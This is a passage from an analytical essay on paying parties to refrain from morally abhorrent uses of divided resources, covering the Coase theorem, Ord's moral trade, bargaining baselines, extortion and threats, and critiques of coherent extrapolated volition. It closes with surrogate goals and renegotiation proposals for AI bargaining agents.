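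This became known as the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they keep whatever rights the law gave them.

In some of Coase's cases, the victim avoids the harm by moving out of the way. If a field earns the farmer $2 a year after costs and the cattle do $3 of damage there, a rancher who is liable for the damage can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty. A moral objector can't avoid the harm this way, so in the cases considered here B must change how it uses its share.

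Tomasik applies the argument to computations that suffer. Many factions might want to run learning programs with "suffering subroutines", which negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, would like to prevent. The negative utilitarians could give the others stars and planets they would otherwise have controlled, or had some chance of controlling, in exchange for using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. They could be generous because, although they need some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, they don't want to fill the cosmos with anything in particular.

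### Trading on moral differences

Ord (2015) gives a general account of such deals in *Moral Trade*, defining them as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause that matters more to the other.

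Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. This still works if one campaign uses money somewhat more effectively than the other, or if each donor thinks their own campaign does.

Victoria could also pay a stranger to stop eating meat. This is closest to A's position, since A wants a moral improvement while B just wants more resources.

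Paying B to refrain satisfies A if A objects to the suffering, but not if A objects to B's cruelty, because taking the money doesn't make B kinder. Ord thinks that even people whose moral theories focus on intentions should see some value in such deals, because societies already deter would-be murderers with the threat of prison, and nobody thinks preventing murders this way is worthless. He adds that people who act compassionately for the wrong reasons may become more compassionate through habit, as Aristotle thought.

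B may also refuse to sell. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred value in return for another. If B regards using its share this way as a religious duty, A might do better to offer B protection for its holy places than to offer it stars. Ord suggests that a special currency that people could exchange only for moral services might make such trades less uncomfortable.

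There is little practical experience with such deals. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with voters in other states. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently over legal questions. Tomasik offers several guesses about why such schemes are rare, including that each side overrates its own campaign and that donors care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

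### Who pays depends on the baseline

Suppose again that only A objects, the parties have equal shares, the utility of a share is its square root, and A suffers an all-or-nothing harm of 1. If B refrains, it loses a fraction c of the utility it would otherwise get, so a share y is worth (1 − c)√y to B.

Suppose that c is 0.1 and that B will go ahead unless A gives it part of A's half. Without a deal, B gets 0.707 and A gets −0.293. B will refrain only if 0.9√y is at least 0.707, so its share y must be at least 0.617. A must therefore give B 0.117 of the stock, a little under a quarter of A's half. A keeps 0.383, which is worth 0.619 to it, and B still gets 0.707.

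If the parties would otherwise draw lots for everything, with no rules, B will accept restraint without payment, just as it would accept a ban, because it expects 0.636 under restraint and only 0.5 from the draw. Whether A has to pay therefore depends on the *baseline*, meaning what each party expects if they reach no agreement.

| Baseline | A without a deal | B without a deal | Least A must pay | A with the deal | B with the deal |
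|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, use allowed | −0.293 | 0.707 | 0.117 | 0.619 | 0.707 |
| Lottery, use allowed | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0.707 | 0.636 |
| Split, use banned | 0.707 | 0.636 | Nothing | No deal needed | No deal needed |

Tomasik's negative utilitarians pay with stars they had only a chance of controlling, which suggests he has something like the lottery in mind. If so, and if the other factions are risk-averse, they might switch to slightly less efficient algorithms without payment, just to avoid the lottery.

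B may not settle for the least it would accept. A standard bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the baseline. If the baseline is the unrestricted split, A keeps only about 8 per cent of the stock, because it has so much to lose if the talks fail. If the baseline is the lottery, A keeps about 26 per cent. A's strong objection weakens its bargaining position in both cases.

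### When A can't pay enough

A can offer no more than it owns, however much it cares. B will refrain only if its total share is at least 0.5/(1 − c)² when the baseline is the unrestricted split, or 0.25/(1 − c)² when it is the lottery. The table shows the least A must give B on top of B's half.

| Cost of restraint, c | Baseline: unrestricted split | Baseline: lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.117 | Nothing |
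| 0.2 | 0.281 | Nothing |
| 0.4 | More than A has | 0.194 |
| 0.45 | More than A has | 0.326 |
| 0.55 | More than A has | More than A has |

If B can insist on an unrestricted split, A can't pay B enough to refrain completely once c exceeds 0.293. If the alternative is the lottery, B needs payment only when c exceeds 0.293, and above 0.5 even A's whole share isn't enough. For example, when c is 0.55, B would get only 0.45 from owning everything and refraining, less than the 0.5 it expects from the lottery. These thresholds are the same whether B's use harms A by 1 or 1,000.

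These limits also mean that free bargaining need not lead to a single outcome. Suppose c is 0.4. If B has the right to go ahead, A can't offer enough to make B stop completely. If the use is banned, B can't offer enough to get permission, because even the whole stock would give A only √1 − 1 = 0, and A already has 0.707. So whether B goes ahead freely or not at all depends on who holds the right.

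Coase's example avoids this because the rancher and the farmer count their gains and losses in dollars, and an extra dollar is worth about the same to both, whoever wins. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains why being able to pay in money helps. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can trade only tokens, standard bargaining rules give them 50 each, which wastes half a billion dollars. If Bob can also pay Alice money, he takes all the tokens and pays her a share of their value. This works best if both sides value the means of payment linearly and have enough of it. When parties divide the cosmos, its resources may also be their only means of payment, and in this example neither party values them linearly.

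### Drawing lots over permission

Parties who maximise expected utility value a chance of getting what they want in proportion to its probability. So if A can't pay B enough to give up the use A objects to, the two can split the resources and draw lots only over whether B may go ahead with that use.

Let c be 0.55, and suppose A and B each keep half and toss a coin to decide whether B may use its half in the way A objects to. A's half is worth 0.707 to it, and it has an even chance of losing 1, so its expected value is 0.207. B's half is worth 0.707 if it wins the toss and 0.318 if it loses, an average of 0.513. Drawing lots for everything would give A an expected value of 0 and B 0.5, so both prefer to toss only for permission.

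The full lottery makes both parties risk all the resources to settle a dispute about one use. If A finds that use equally bad at any scale, limiting its scale doesn't give A a compromise. But the parties can still divide the resources and draw lots only over whether to permit the use, so neither risks losing its share.

The odds need not be even. B prefers the draw for permission to the full lottery if B's chance of winning permission is above 1 − 0.293/c, and A prefers it if that chance is below 0.707. Some odds therefore suit both whenever c is below 1. If c is 0.8, any chance between about 0.634 and 0.707 will do. A stronger objection from A narrows this range. If A's loss from the use were 10, A would accept at most a 0.52 chance, and a draw without payments could suit both only up to c = 0.61.

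Ord compares payments with lotteries in a case where two people could achieve more by working on one project together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin to decide which project to join, or one could join the other's in return for a donation to a cause the joiner chooses. He concludes that payments do better unless their value is far from proportional to their size. This exception applies in the worked example, because A's last few units of resources are worth the most to it. With the lottery as baseline, A does better by paying if c is below about 0.47 and by drawing lots over permission if c is higher.

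A can also combine the two. If B can insist on an unrestricted split and c is 0.4, A can't buy complete restraint. But it could give B 0.3 of the stock in return for a 52 per cent chance that B must refrain. B is then no worse off, and A expects −0.029 instead of −0.293.

This settles the matter only between A and B. If B would use its share to torment minds, the possible victims have no say in the odds. Ord points out more generally that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the judgment of those who make it.

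### Two problems of trust

The first problem is whether a party keeps its promise, which Ord calls *factual trust*. A customer can look at the apples before paying, but Victoria doesn't see what Paul eats. Each could gain by cheating while the other keeps the bargain, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If they check each year and can end the deal at any time, each has a reason to keep cooperating. They could also put money in escrow, which anyone who cheats would forfeit. A large enough deposit can deter even cheating that would probably go unnoticed.

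Galaxies are hard to take back once handed over, so A might do better to transfer its 0.117 in instalments as B's record of restraint grows. B would then worry that A might stop. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a party should break its promise if it can do so without punishment or loss of reputation. A suffering-minimiser could use the stars it kept to prevent suffering elsewhere, so B has reason to doubt its word. A partner who thinks it wrong to break a promise whatever the results is easier to trust.

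The second problem is *counterfactual trust*, which is trust that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case Victoria's money changes nothing for animals. Contracts don't help, because no court can observe what Paul would have done, and he may not know either. The problem hardly arises when someone buys vegetables, since nobody expects the greengrocer to give them away.

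In the worked example, both problems matter only through how much the deal lowers the chance that B goes ahead. Giving B 0.117 of the stock lowers A's utility by 0.088, from 0.707 to 0.619, while the use itself would lower it by 1. A therefore gains if the deal lowers the chance of the use by more than about nine percentage points. A should make the deal if B was certain to go ahead and will keep its promise only one time in ten. A should also make it if B is completely reliable but had only a one-in-ten chance of going ahead, even though nine times in ten B would have held back without the payment.

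Parties that strongly object to a use can make deals with partners they barely trust, but they will waste many of their payments. B, the party being paid, also has a reason to make its plans look more certain than they are.

Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest between friends, or people known to be honest, in deals that last about a year. A permanent deal between rival factions is nearly the opposite. A would have to guess what B would have done over millions of years, during which B might have lost interest in the use anyway. A short deal would be easier to price, but A would face a new demand each time it expired.

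### Several objectors and several sellers

Suppose A's half belongs to ten separate parties, each with a twentieth of the stock, and B's use lowers each one's utility by 1. With c at 0.1 and the unrestricted split as the baseline, B still wants 0.117 of the total to give up the use. If all ten contribute equally, each ends up with a utility of 0.196. But a party that contributes nothing while the others cover its part gets 0.224, because it benefits from B giving up the use whether or not it contributes.

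Three of the ten together own enough to pay B, and each would still get 0.104, compared with −0.776 if B goes ahead. Two together don't own enough. So three parties might pay while seven free-ride, but each has a reason to wait in the hope of being one of the seven, and if too many wait, nobody pays. The objectors could make pledges that bind only if they add up to 0.117. This protects contributors from paying for nothing, but it doesn't stop a party from staying out in the hope that others will pledge more.

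The reverse problem arises if B's half belongs to ten parties who all plan the same use. A needs all ten to refrain, because any one of them can cause the full harm. If A compensates nine of them, it has given up about 0.106 of the stock and still suffers the full harm, so the tenth can demand nearly everything A has left. Each party would therefore like to sign last. If the harm to A were proportional to the amount of the use, each agreement would remove a tenth of the harm, and no single party could hold out for so much.

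Coase thought direct regulation was most likely to do better than bargaining when many people were involved, as with smoke over a city. He also warned that regulation is costly, and that general rules will sometimes apply where they make no sense. If nearly everyone abhors a use, banning it for everyone avoids having to collect money from every objector and negotiate with every party that would be paid to give it up.

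### Agreements that fall apart

Even if bargaining is free and nobody can avoid contributing, an agreement among three or more parties may not last. Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, describe neighbours who each have a bag of garbage to dump in somebody's yard. If there are three neighbours and each bag makes the yard's owner worse off by 1, their total loss is 3 wherever the bags go. But any two neighbours can dump both their bags on the third, who can dump at most one bag on them.

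A pair can therefore limit its joint cost to 1, and will break away from any agreement that costs it more. If none of the three possible pairs bears more than 1, their costs add up to at most 3. That sum counts each neighbour twice, so the three neighbours together bear at most 1.5. But the garbage costs them 3, so under every agreement some pair would do better by leaving, however the neighbours compensate one another. Economists call the set of agreements that no group could improve on by breaking away the *core*, and here the core is empty.

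The core is also empty if the harm levels off, so that a yard with two or three bags costs its owner 2. The neighbours could then reduce the total cost to 2 by putting all the bags in one yard and compensating its owner, but this is still more than 1.5. With only two neighbours, the core is not empty, because neither has anyone to form a coalition with.

The garbage game best fits harms that a party can aim at a chosen neighbour, such as creating a hell for simulated copies of that neighbour's heroes. A 1981 example by the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen is closer to paying for restraint. Smoke from two factories raises a laundry's costs, and any of the three businesses can merge or make deals. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) set out the example's numbers in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*.

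| Firms acting together | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| Factory 1 alone | 3,000 |
| Factory 2 alone | 8,000 |
| Laundry alone | 24,000 |
| Both factories | 15,000 |
| Factory 1 and the laundry | 31,000 |
| Factory 2 and the laundry | 36,000 |
| All three | 40,000 |

The best outcome is for the laundry to pay both factories to close. Suppose they agree that Factory 1 gets 5,000, Factory 2 gets 10,000 and the laundry keeps 25,000. Factory 1 and the laundry can get more by making a separate deal, which gives them 5,500 and 25,500 and leaves Factory 2 with 8,000. Factory 2 can then offer the laundry 26,000 and keep 10,000, which leaves Factory 1 with 3,000. Factory 1 can respond by joining Factory 2, with 4,000 for itself and 11,000 for Factory 2, which leaves the laundry with 24,000. The laundry can win Factory 1 back by offering it 5,500 again, and the cycle repeats.

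This happens only if the factories have the right to pollute. If they are liable for the damage, then to stay open they would have to pay the laundry 16,000, but together they earn only 15,000. So they close, the laundry keeps the full 40,000, and no group can do better by leaving. The starting rights therefore affect whether an agreement lasts, as well as who pays for it. If the law lets several parties continue an abhorrent use until somebody pays them to stop, the objector may never finish negotiating. A ban from the start leaves the objector much less to negotiate.

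Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Coase replied in 1981 that a world without bargaining costs is interesting only as a step towards studying the real one. Aivazian and Callen later answered that bargaining costs can make agreements less stable if they rise steeply with the number of parties. But Guzzini and Palestrini show that a fixed cost per agreement makes instability less likely, and so does a large enough loss of reputation for anyone who walks out. They don't claim that the parties will reach the best agreement to begin with.

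Contracts that nobody can leave without everyone's consent would also end the cycle, but they might lock in a bad deal between whichever two parties sign first. Whether a stable agreement exists also depends on what outsiders do when a group breaks away. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* makes a different assumption about how outsiders respond, and proves that a stable agreement then exists among countries that pollute one another. The agreement combines coordinated cuts in pollution with payments between countries.

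### Parties who value resources linearly

If both parties value their own shares linearly, B gets 0.5 from the unrestricted split and expects 0.5 from the lottery, so A must pay B the same amount under either baseline. With c at 0.1, B wants a share of 0.556, so A pays 0.056 and keeps 0.444. A would otherwise get −0.5 from the split or expect 0 from the lottery, so it gains a lot even if neither party is risk-averse.

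This may seem at odds with Forethought's pessimism about trade between linear views. People with different linear views can gain from a *hybrid good*, a use of the same resources that satisfies both views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. But if only something very specific produces the most value per unit of resources on each view, a hybrid will probably be poor by both standards, so each side might as well use its own share to build exactly what it wants.

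Parties with similar views may have the least to offer each other. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but want to worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because no act worships both gods at once. Two utilitarians could have the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

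This pessimism mainly concerns trades in which each side wants more of its own ideal. Paying a party for restraint is different if the abhorrent use is a side effect of what that party wants. Forethought itself expects that a minority who care about digital minds could greatly improve those minds' lives by bargaining with an indifferent majority, if the improvements take few enough resources. This corresponds to a small c in the worked example.

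If B's ideal is so specific that any change ruins it, c is close to 1. A's payments then partly defeat their purpose, because B can put the resources it receives to the abhorrent use. Suppose both parties value resources linearly and A's harm is proportional to how much B devotes to that use. If c is 0.9, B wants 0.9 of a unit for every unit it withholds from the abhorrent use. If B then puts the whole payment to that use, the net reduction is only 0.1 of a unit. A therefore gains only if a unit of the abhorrent use harms it more than nine times as much as a unit of its own resources is worth to it. If c is 0.1, A gains as long as the harm is more than about a ninth of that worth.

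## Threats and the reward for objectionable preferences

When A gives B extra resources in return for not using its share in an abhorrent way, B gains a reason to want that use, or to seem to want it. A neighbour who plans to torment someone gets a bigger share of the stock than one who never thought of doing so.

In the standard example, refraining reduces B's utility by a tenth, so A has to give B an extra 0.117 of the stock to compensate. This is the smallest transfer a sincere B would accept, and it leaves B's utility unchanged at 0.707. But if B has no interest in the use and merely convinces A that it does, refraining doesn't reduce its utility. Its share of 0.617 then gives it a utility of 0.786, which is 11 per cent more than it would otherwise have had.

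A bolder pretender could claim that refraining would reduce its utility by 29 per cent. A would then have to give up 0.492 of the stock, nearly all of its half, and would still prefer this to the abhorrent use. Scepticism doesn't help A much, because its objection is so strong that giving up 0.117 is worthwhile even if there are ten pretenders for every sincere party.

### Wanting, pretending and threatening

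A *threat* is a commitment to do something another party dislikes unless that party makes a concession. B may threaten to use its share in a way it doesn't want at all, even one that would leave it worse off. B could also change its own values, or those of the AIs that will act for it, to create a real wish for that use. B can make the same demand in each case, but what it does without a concession will differ.

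| B's position | If nobody could ever pay | If A could pay but refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere preference | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Pretended preference | Refrains | Refrains |
| Conditional threat | Refrains | Goes ahead, if the commitment holds |
| Cultivated preference | Would not have acquired it | Goes ahead |

If B is pretending, A loses nothing by refusing. If B is threatening, A may suffer the harm, but refusing discourages future threats. If B is sincere, A suffers the harm and deters nobody, because B wasn't seeking payment. Secrecy is some evidence of sincerity. A party that wants a torture chamber for its own sake would build one even if A could never find out, whereas a party that wants payment needs A to know.

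Cultivated preferences are the hardest to deal with, because B could pass any test of its present sincerity. Suppose B builds a successor that really wants the use and would devote 5 per cent of its share to it. By its original values, B gains 0.079 if A gives it 0.117 and loses 0.018 if A refuses. Building the successor is therefore worthwhile for B if the chance that A agrees is above about 19 per cent.

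### Do payments invite extortion?

Economists raised this problem soon after Coase published his argument about bargaining between neighbours. As Medema recounts in *The World(s) in the Model(s)* (2014), Stanislaw Wellisz suggested in 1964 that people might collect bribes by threatening to start harmful activities.

Coase's rancher can illustrate this. Suppose the third steer would destroy $3 worth of the farmer's crops and also lose the rancher $1, so the rancher has no reason to want it. If the law lets cattle stray, he can still say he will buy it, and the farmer would pay up to $3 to stop him.

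One can defend Coase if the rancher never has to carry out his threat. No steer then appears whichever party the law favors, so the threat transfers money without destroying any crops. But if the farmer doubts the threat, the rancher may buy the steer to prove he is serious, which loses him $1 and destroys $3 worth of crops.

George Daly and Fred Giertz took up the question in *Externalities, Extortion, and Efficiency* (1975), and Harold Demsetz and Daniel Bromley published responses in 1978. In *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’* (2014), Medema concludes that each economist's verdict depended on how he modelled Coase's world. Coase left many assumptions unstated, so economists who supplied different ones could reach opposite conclusions about the theorem.

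A related dispute was about newcomers. David Bramhall and Edwin Mills argued in 1966 that paying polluters to cut back raises their profits, which attracts more firms to the industry and eventually increases pollution. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had made a similar point in 1965 but withdrew it in 1968, arguing that bargaining would solve the long-run problem just as it solved the short-run one. Warren Nutter added that the legal rule would affect only how the owners of two adjoining plots divided the rent from the land.

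Nutter's defence works best when the number of plots is fixed, so that nobody can acquire a right to payment by moving in. Herbert Mohring and J. Hayden Boyd objected in 1971 that courts don't grant such rights as lump sums, because people are rewarded only if they carry on particular activities. The confectioner whose mortars disturbed his neighbour could be paid to stop using them only if he was using them.

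Payments for restraint in a division of the cosmos have the same feature. If A paid every neighbour a fixed sum regardless of its wishes, nobody would gain by becoming cruel, but the sum would not buy restraint from those who already were. If A pays only neighbours who want to do something abhorrent, any party can qualify for payment by changing its values. Calabresi's answer would require A to bargain with everyone who might qualify. There could be an enormous number of them if the parties can create new minds with few resources and each new mind can demand payment.

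### Threats that change the baseline

John Nash's rule for dividing the gains from a deal takes the baseline as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties set the baseline by each committing to a threat. The baseline is the outcome if both carry out their threats, and the parties then bargain over how to divide the gains from avoiding it.

Suppose the parties can transfer utility between themselves one for one, and the best deal is worth T in total. If the threats would leave A with a and B with b, Nash's solution gives

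A: (T + a − b)/2

B: (T − a + b)/2

Each party's result depends on the difference between a and b, so B gains from any threat that would hurt A more than it hurts B. If T is 100 and each party would have 40 without a deal, each gets 50. If B commits to an action that would lower its own no-deal payoff by 10 and A's by 40, those payoffs become 30 for B and 0 for A, so B gets 65 and A gets 35. If A can make an equally damaging threat, both no-deal payoffs fall to −10 and each party gets 50 again, but both would now be far worse off if the talks failed.

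The effect is larger in the square-root example. If B doesn't want the abhorrent use but can commit to it at no cost to itself, A's baseline falls from 0.707 to −0.293. Nash's rule then gives B about 88 per cent of the stock, although the parties started with half each and B gives up nothing it values.

Nash assumes that the parties know each other's utilities and must carry out their threats if they fail to agree. Under these assumptions, neither party suffers the threatened harm, because both prefer the deal. But real parties might misjudge each other or make incompatible commitments.

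### A parliament with a few fanatics

A party can gain from a hostile wish even if it never makes a threat. The thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* shows how, using an AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Cederborg considers a version in which a simulated parliament settles their disagreements:

1. Each person has a delegate who represents her interests perfectly. The delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build.
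2. They negotiate as if one vote drawn at random would decide, although nobody actually makes such a draw.
3. A tiny group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and wants them punished as severely as possible. This is the fanatics' sincere moral view and not a bargaining tactic.
4. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment. The other delegates must treat this outcome as having a chance equal to the fanatics' share of the votes.
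5. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one.
6. The heretics' delegates can remove the risk only by voting for the lesser punishment as well. If they do, almost everyone votes for it and the AI carries it out.

The assumed random draw prevents any solid majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else. It gives each small group some bargaining power, but it gives the most to groups that would do the most damage if they won.

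Suppose one person in a million is a fanatic. Let a heretic's best outcome be worth 1 to her, and let the maximum punishment be a billion times as bad as that outcome is good. Even if every other vote would bring about her best outcome, her expected value without a deal is

0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ −999

Her delegate should therefore accept any certain outcome better than −999, which could mean a loss of up to about 1,000 compared with her best outcome. In Cederborg's example, the lesser punishment involves creating 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as possible, and tormenting each mind for 10¹⁵ subjective years. She would accept even this if the AI could devise something far worse.

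The argument depends on step 5. A one-in-a-million chance of a punishment of a billion averages 1,000. If the fanatics valued punishment in proportion to its severity, they would demand a guaranteed punishment of at least 1,000, while the heretics would accept at most 999. No such deal would be possible, and the fanatics would lose the vote because nobody really draws lots. But if the fanatics' satisfaction grows with the square root of the punishment, a guaranteed punishment of 0.001 is enough for them, and any punishment between 0.001 and 999 could suit both sides.

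This range exists because the fanatics are risk-averse about cruelty. Risk aversion about resources lets both parties gain from compromise in the basic argument for splitting, but here risk aversion about cruelty lets a few fanatics turn a tiny imagined chance of the worst outcome into the certainty of a terrible one.

### Yudkowsky's response

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, accepted the criticism. In a note added to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in 2023, he traces the problem to the baseline, in which each agent has a random chance of becoming dictator. He calls agents who sincerely want the opposite of what others want "spoilants". They gain power if most people's utilities have "negative skew", meaning that the resources needed to give someone 1 unit of good could instead do her 100 units of harm.

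In Yudkowsky's example, 1 per cent of a population would like to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under a random dictator, the others' expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1 per cent can demand all the resources in return for not building hell.

He agrees that nobody should negotiate from this baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement the proposal, which he thinks ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried anyway.

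The same article presents the parliament's sensitivity to strong wishes as an advantage. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a future with superintelligence, so even a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. But a rule that favors strong wishes also helps people who strongly want to hurt others. A designer who wants to protect animals this way has to explain why the wish to protect them should count and the wish to punish heretics should not.

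### How far the thought experiment reaches

One could object that the argument relies on a tiny chance of an enormous harm. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best was good, one fanatic in a million could extract no more than two millionths of what a person wants. So the result depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the best is good, and advanced technology might make happiness and suffering closer in intensity.

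With a larger group, the numbers need not be so extreme. In the survey on building a hell, the lowest national share of people who met all three conditions was 11 per cent. If 11 per cent of delegates wanted maximum punishment, and the worst outcome was as bad as the best was good, the others could expect a value of 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 from the draw, where their best outcome is worth 1. They would give up as much as 22 per cent of their best outcome to avoid the draw.

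A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggests a smaller example with five people, one of them sadistic, and a choice between cake and spanking. Suppose each of the other four thinks a spanking is five times as bad as cake is good. A random dictator would give each of them an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they would give up their cake to avoid the risk.

The delegates represent what people would want after reflection, and reflection might remove the wish to punish. But if it only made fanatics rare, the few who remained could still have a lot of power, because their influence depends on their number multiplied by the harm they want to do.

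Perfect delegates would also recognize a pretended wish. But people who heard about the rule beforehand might cultivate a real wish in themselves or their followers, and it would count if it survived reflection. Excluding known fanatics would solve the problem in the example, but someone would have to decide who was a fanatic, and people might fight over that.

Majority rule would take away the fanatics' imagined chance of winning, but it would expose minorities to the majority's wishes. A procedure that is safe against a few fanatics can therefore still be dangerous if hostile wishes are common. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg examines AIs that follow majorities.

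### How much value executed threats could destroy

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that threats can do great damage when carried out, even if they use few resources. In one example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

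Suppose a fraction t of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does R times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. If value is linear, the future is worth

(1 − t) − R × t

as a fraction of what it could have been. If R is 1, spending 1 per cent on threats reduces the total by only 2 per cent. If R is 99, the same 1 per cent cancels everything else.

R could be high because a moral view gives more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce. A limit on how good the future can be has a similar effect if the view adds up good and bad things separately, because happiness beyond the limit then can't make up for suffering, however many resources people use to create it. If the view combines good and bad things before applying the limit, a large surplus of good things can offset some bad ones.

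Forethought assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources and asks whether the future would still achieve most of the value it could.

| The moral view | Would the future still be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Good has a limit, good and bad combined, bad not weighted heavily | Likely |
| Good has a limit, good and bad combined, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |
| Good has a limit, good and bad added up separately | Unlikely |
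| Good has no limit, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain |
| Good has no limit, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely |

If good and bad have separate limits of equal size, a large civilisation might reach both, making the future's total value zero. If bad has no limit, the total would probably be negative.

The argument shows how sensitive these views are to threats, but not how common threats would be. Forethought gives no estimate of the fraction t, and says that it hasn't studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing on them. Parties who understood each other perfectly would have little reason to let talks break down, so the argument depends on errors, bluffs or incompatible commitments. The fraction t should count only the harms that matter on the view in question, and these need not involve suffering. For example, a threat could be to destroy something sacred to one party.

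Forethought also points out that threats can do damage even if no one carries them out. People with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who are willing to do so.

### Refusing to pay

A could announce that it will never pay for restraint. If others believe this, they have nothing to gain from A by making threats or faking abhorrent preferences, and no financial reason to develop such preferences.

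By refusing to pay, A also loses deals with a B who sincerely wants the abhorrent use. Refusing is better for A than paying anyone who asks, but only if the chance that B sincerely wants that use, before any payment can influence B, is below about 9 per cent. Refusing is therefore likely to be a poor policy for a strong objector who has many sincere opponents.

A also has to commit to refusing before B commits to the threat. If B has already bound itself, A's announcement comes too late, and both may end up with the harm. An AI or a movement that makes threats without considering how others will respond may not be deterred at all. If the threatened harm would fall on animals or created minds, they also suffer when A refuses and B carries out the threat.

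A might instead pay only for wishes that a party held before payments became possible. This would exclude newly cultivated wishes, and would be similar to fixing the number of plots in Nutter's example. A would need reliable records of what each party wanted, and these would be easier to inspect for an AI whose training history had survived than for a religious movement. The rule would still reward parties who had anticipated the payments.

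### Baselines that exclude harm

The parties could agree to measure gains from a baseline in which nobody uses resources to hurt others. In Yudkowsky's example, a dictator drawn from the hostile 1 per cent could then keep all the resources but could not build hell. If this left everyone else with nothing, their expected value would be 0.99 instead of −0.01. They would then give up at most 0.01 to avoid the draw, so the hostile group's influence would be in proportion to its size.

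Cederborg's own rule ignores most hostile preferences about a person unless she approves of counting them. It would similarly remove the maximum punishment from the negotiation, so nobody would need to accept the lesser one.

Such a baseline assumes the parties can agree on what counts as harm. If a religious group could describe happy digital minds as a harm to believers, it could demand payment for tolerating them. The parties could start from the distinction ordinary law makes between deliberate injury, negligence and accident. But this means giving up the idea that bargaining works equally well from any initial allocation of rights, since the law would first have to deny people the right to inflict harm as leverage.

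A baseline without harm can also be hard to enforce. A rule written into an AI can ignore what the fanatics would do to others if talks failed, but a treaty can do so only if someone is able to stop them. If B could really build a hell after leaving the talks, A's true alternative to a deal includes that hell, whatever baseline the treaty sets. A baseline without harm therefore works best when the parties negotiate under a common authority, or before anyone has the means to do the harm.

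### Making threats illegal

A law against threats would need courts that could tell a threat from an honest offer. A sincere party, a pretender or a blackmailer might say, "I plan to build this, but I would stop for a tenth of your galaxies." The court would have to establish what the speaker would have done if nobody could offer anything in return for stopping, which A also finds hard to know.

The law would also not cover people who sincerely want the abhorrent use and never ask for payment. Cederborg's fanatics, for example, would not be guilty of extortion, because they would vote for punishment even if they gained nothing from it. A ban on the use itself would apply to all of these parties, whatever their motives. Parties could still threaten to do something legal, such as withdrawing from a joint defence system or making art that another party finds unbearable.

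Forethought doubts that all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable. A party that expects to profit from threats loses by agreeing to a ban, so the others may have to offer it something in return. This would reward the party for its ability to make threats, even though it never makes one.

### Making threats less harmful

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for studying a less direct defence, the *safe Pareto improvement*. This is a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties still make the same demands, but failure to agree does less damage.

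One example is a *surrogate goal*. A gives the AI that will act for it a new aversion to something harmless, such as making platinum spheres, before anyone threatens A. The AI must concede to threats to make spheres as often as it would to equally credible threats to torment minds. If making spheres takes slightly fewer of B's resources than tormenting minds, B will threaten to make spheres.

Suppose A's AI gives in to 60 per cent of B's threats, conceding 10 units each time, and B carries out the other 40 per cent. If each threat carried out does 100 units of harm, A expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 units per threat. If it produces only spheres, A expects to lose 6. B receives the same concessions in both cases but spends a little less on carrying out its threats in the second.

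Another version is a *renegotiation* agreement. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents bargain over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They keep these demands but agree in advance that, if the demands clash, they will fight for control without the device. The outcome may still be bad, but it is better for both than the device going off.

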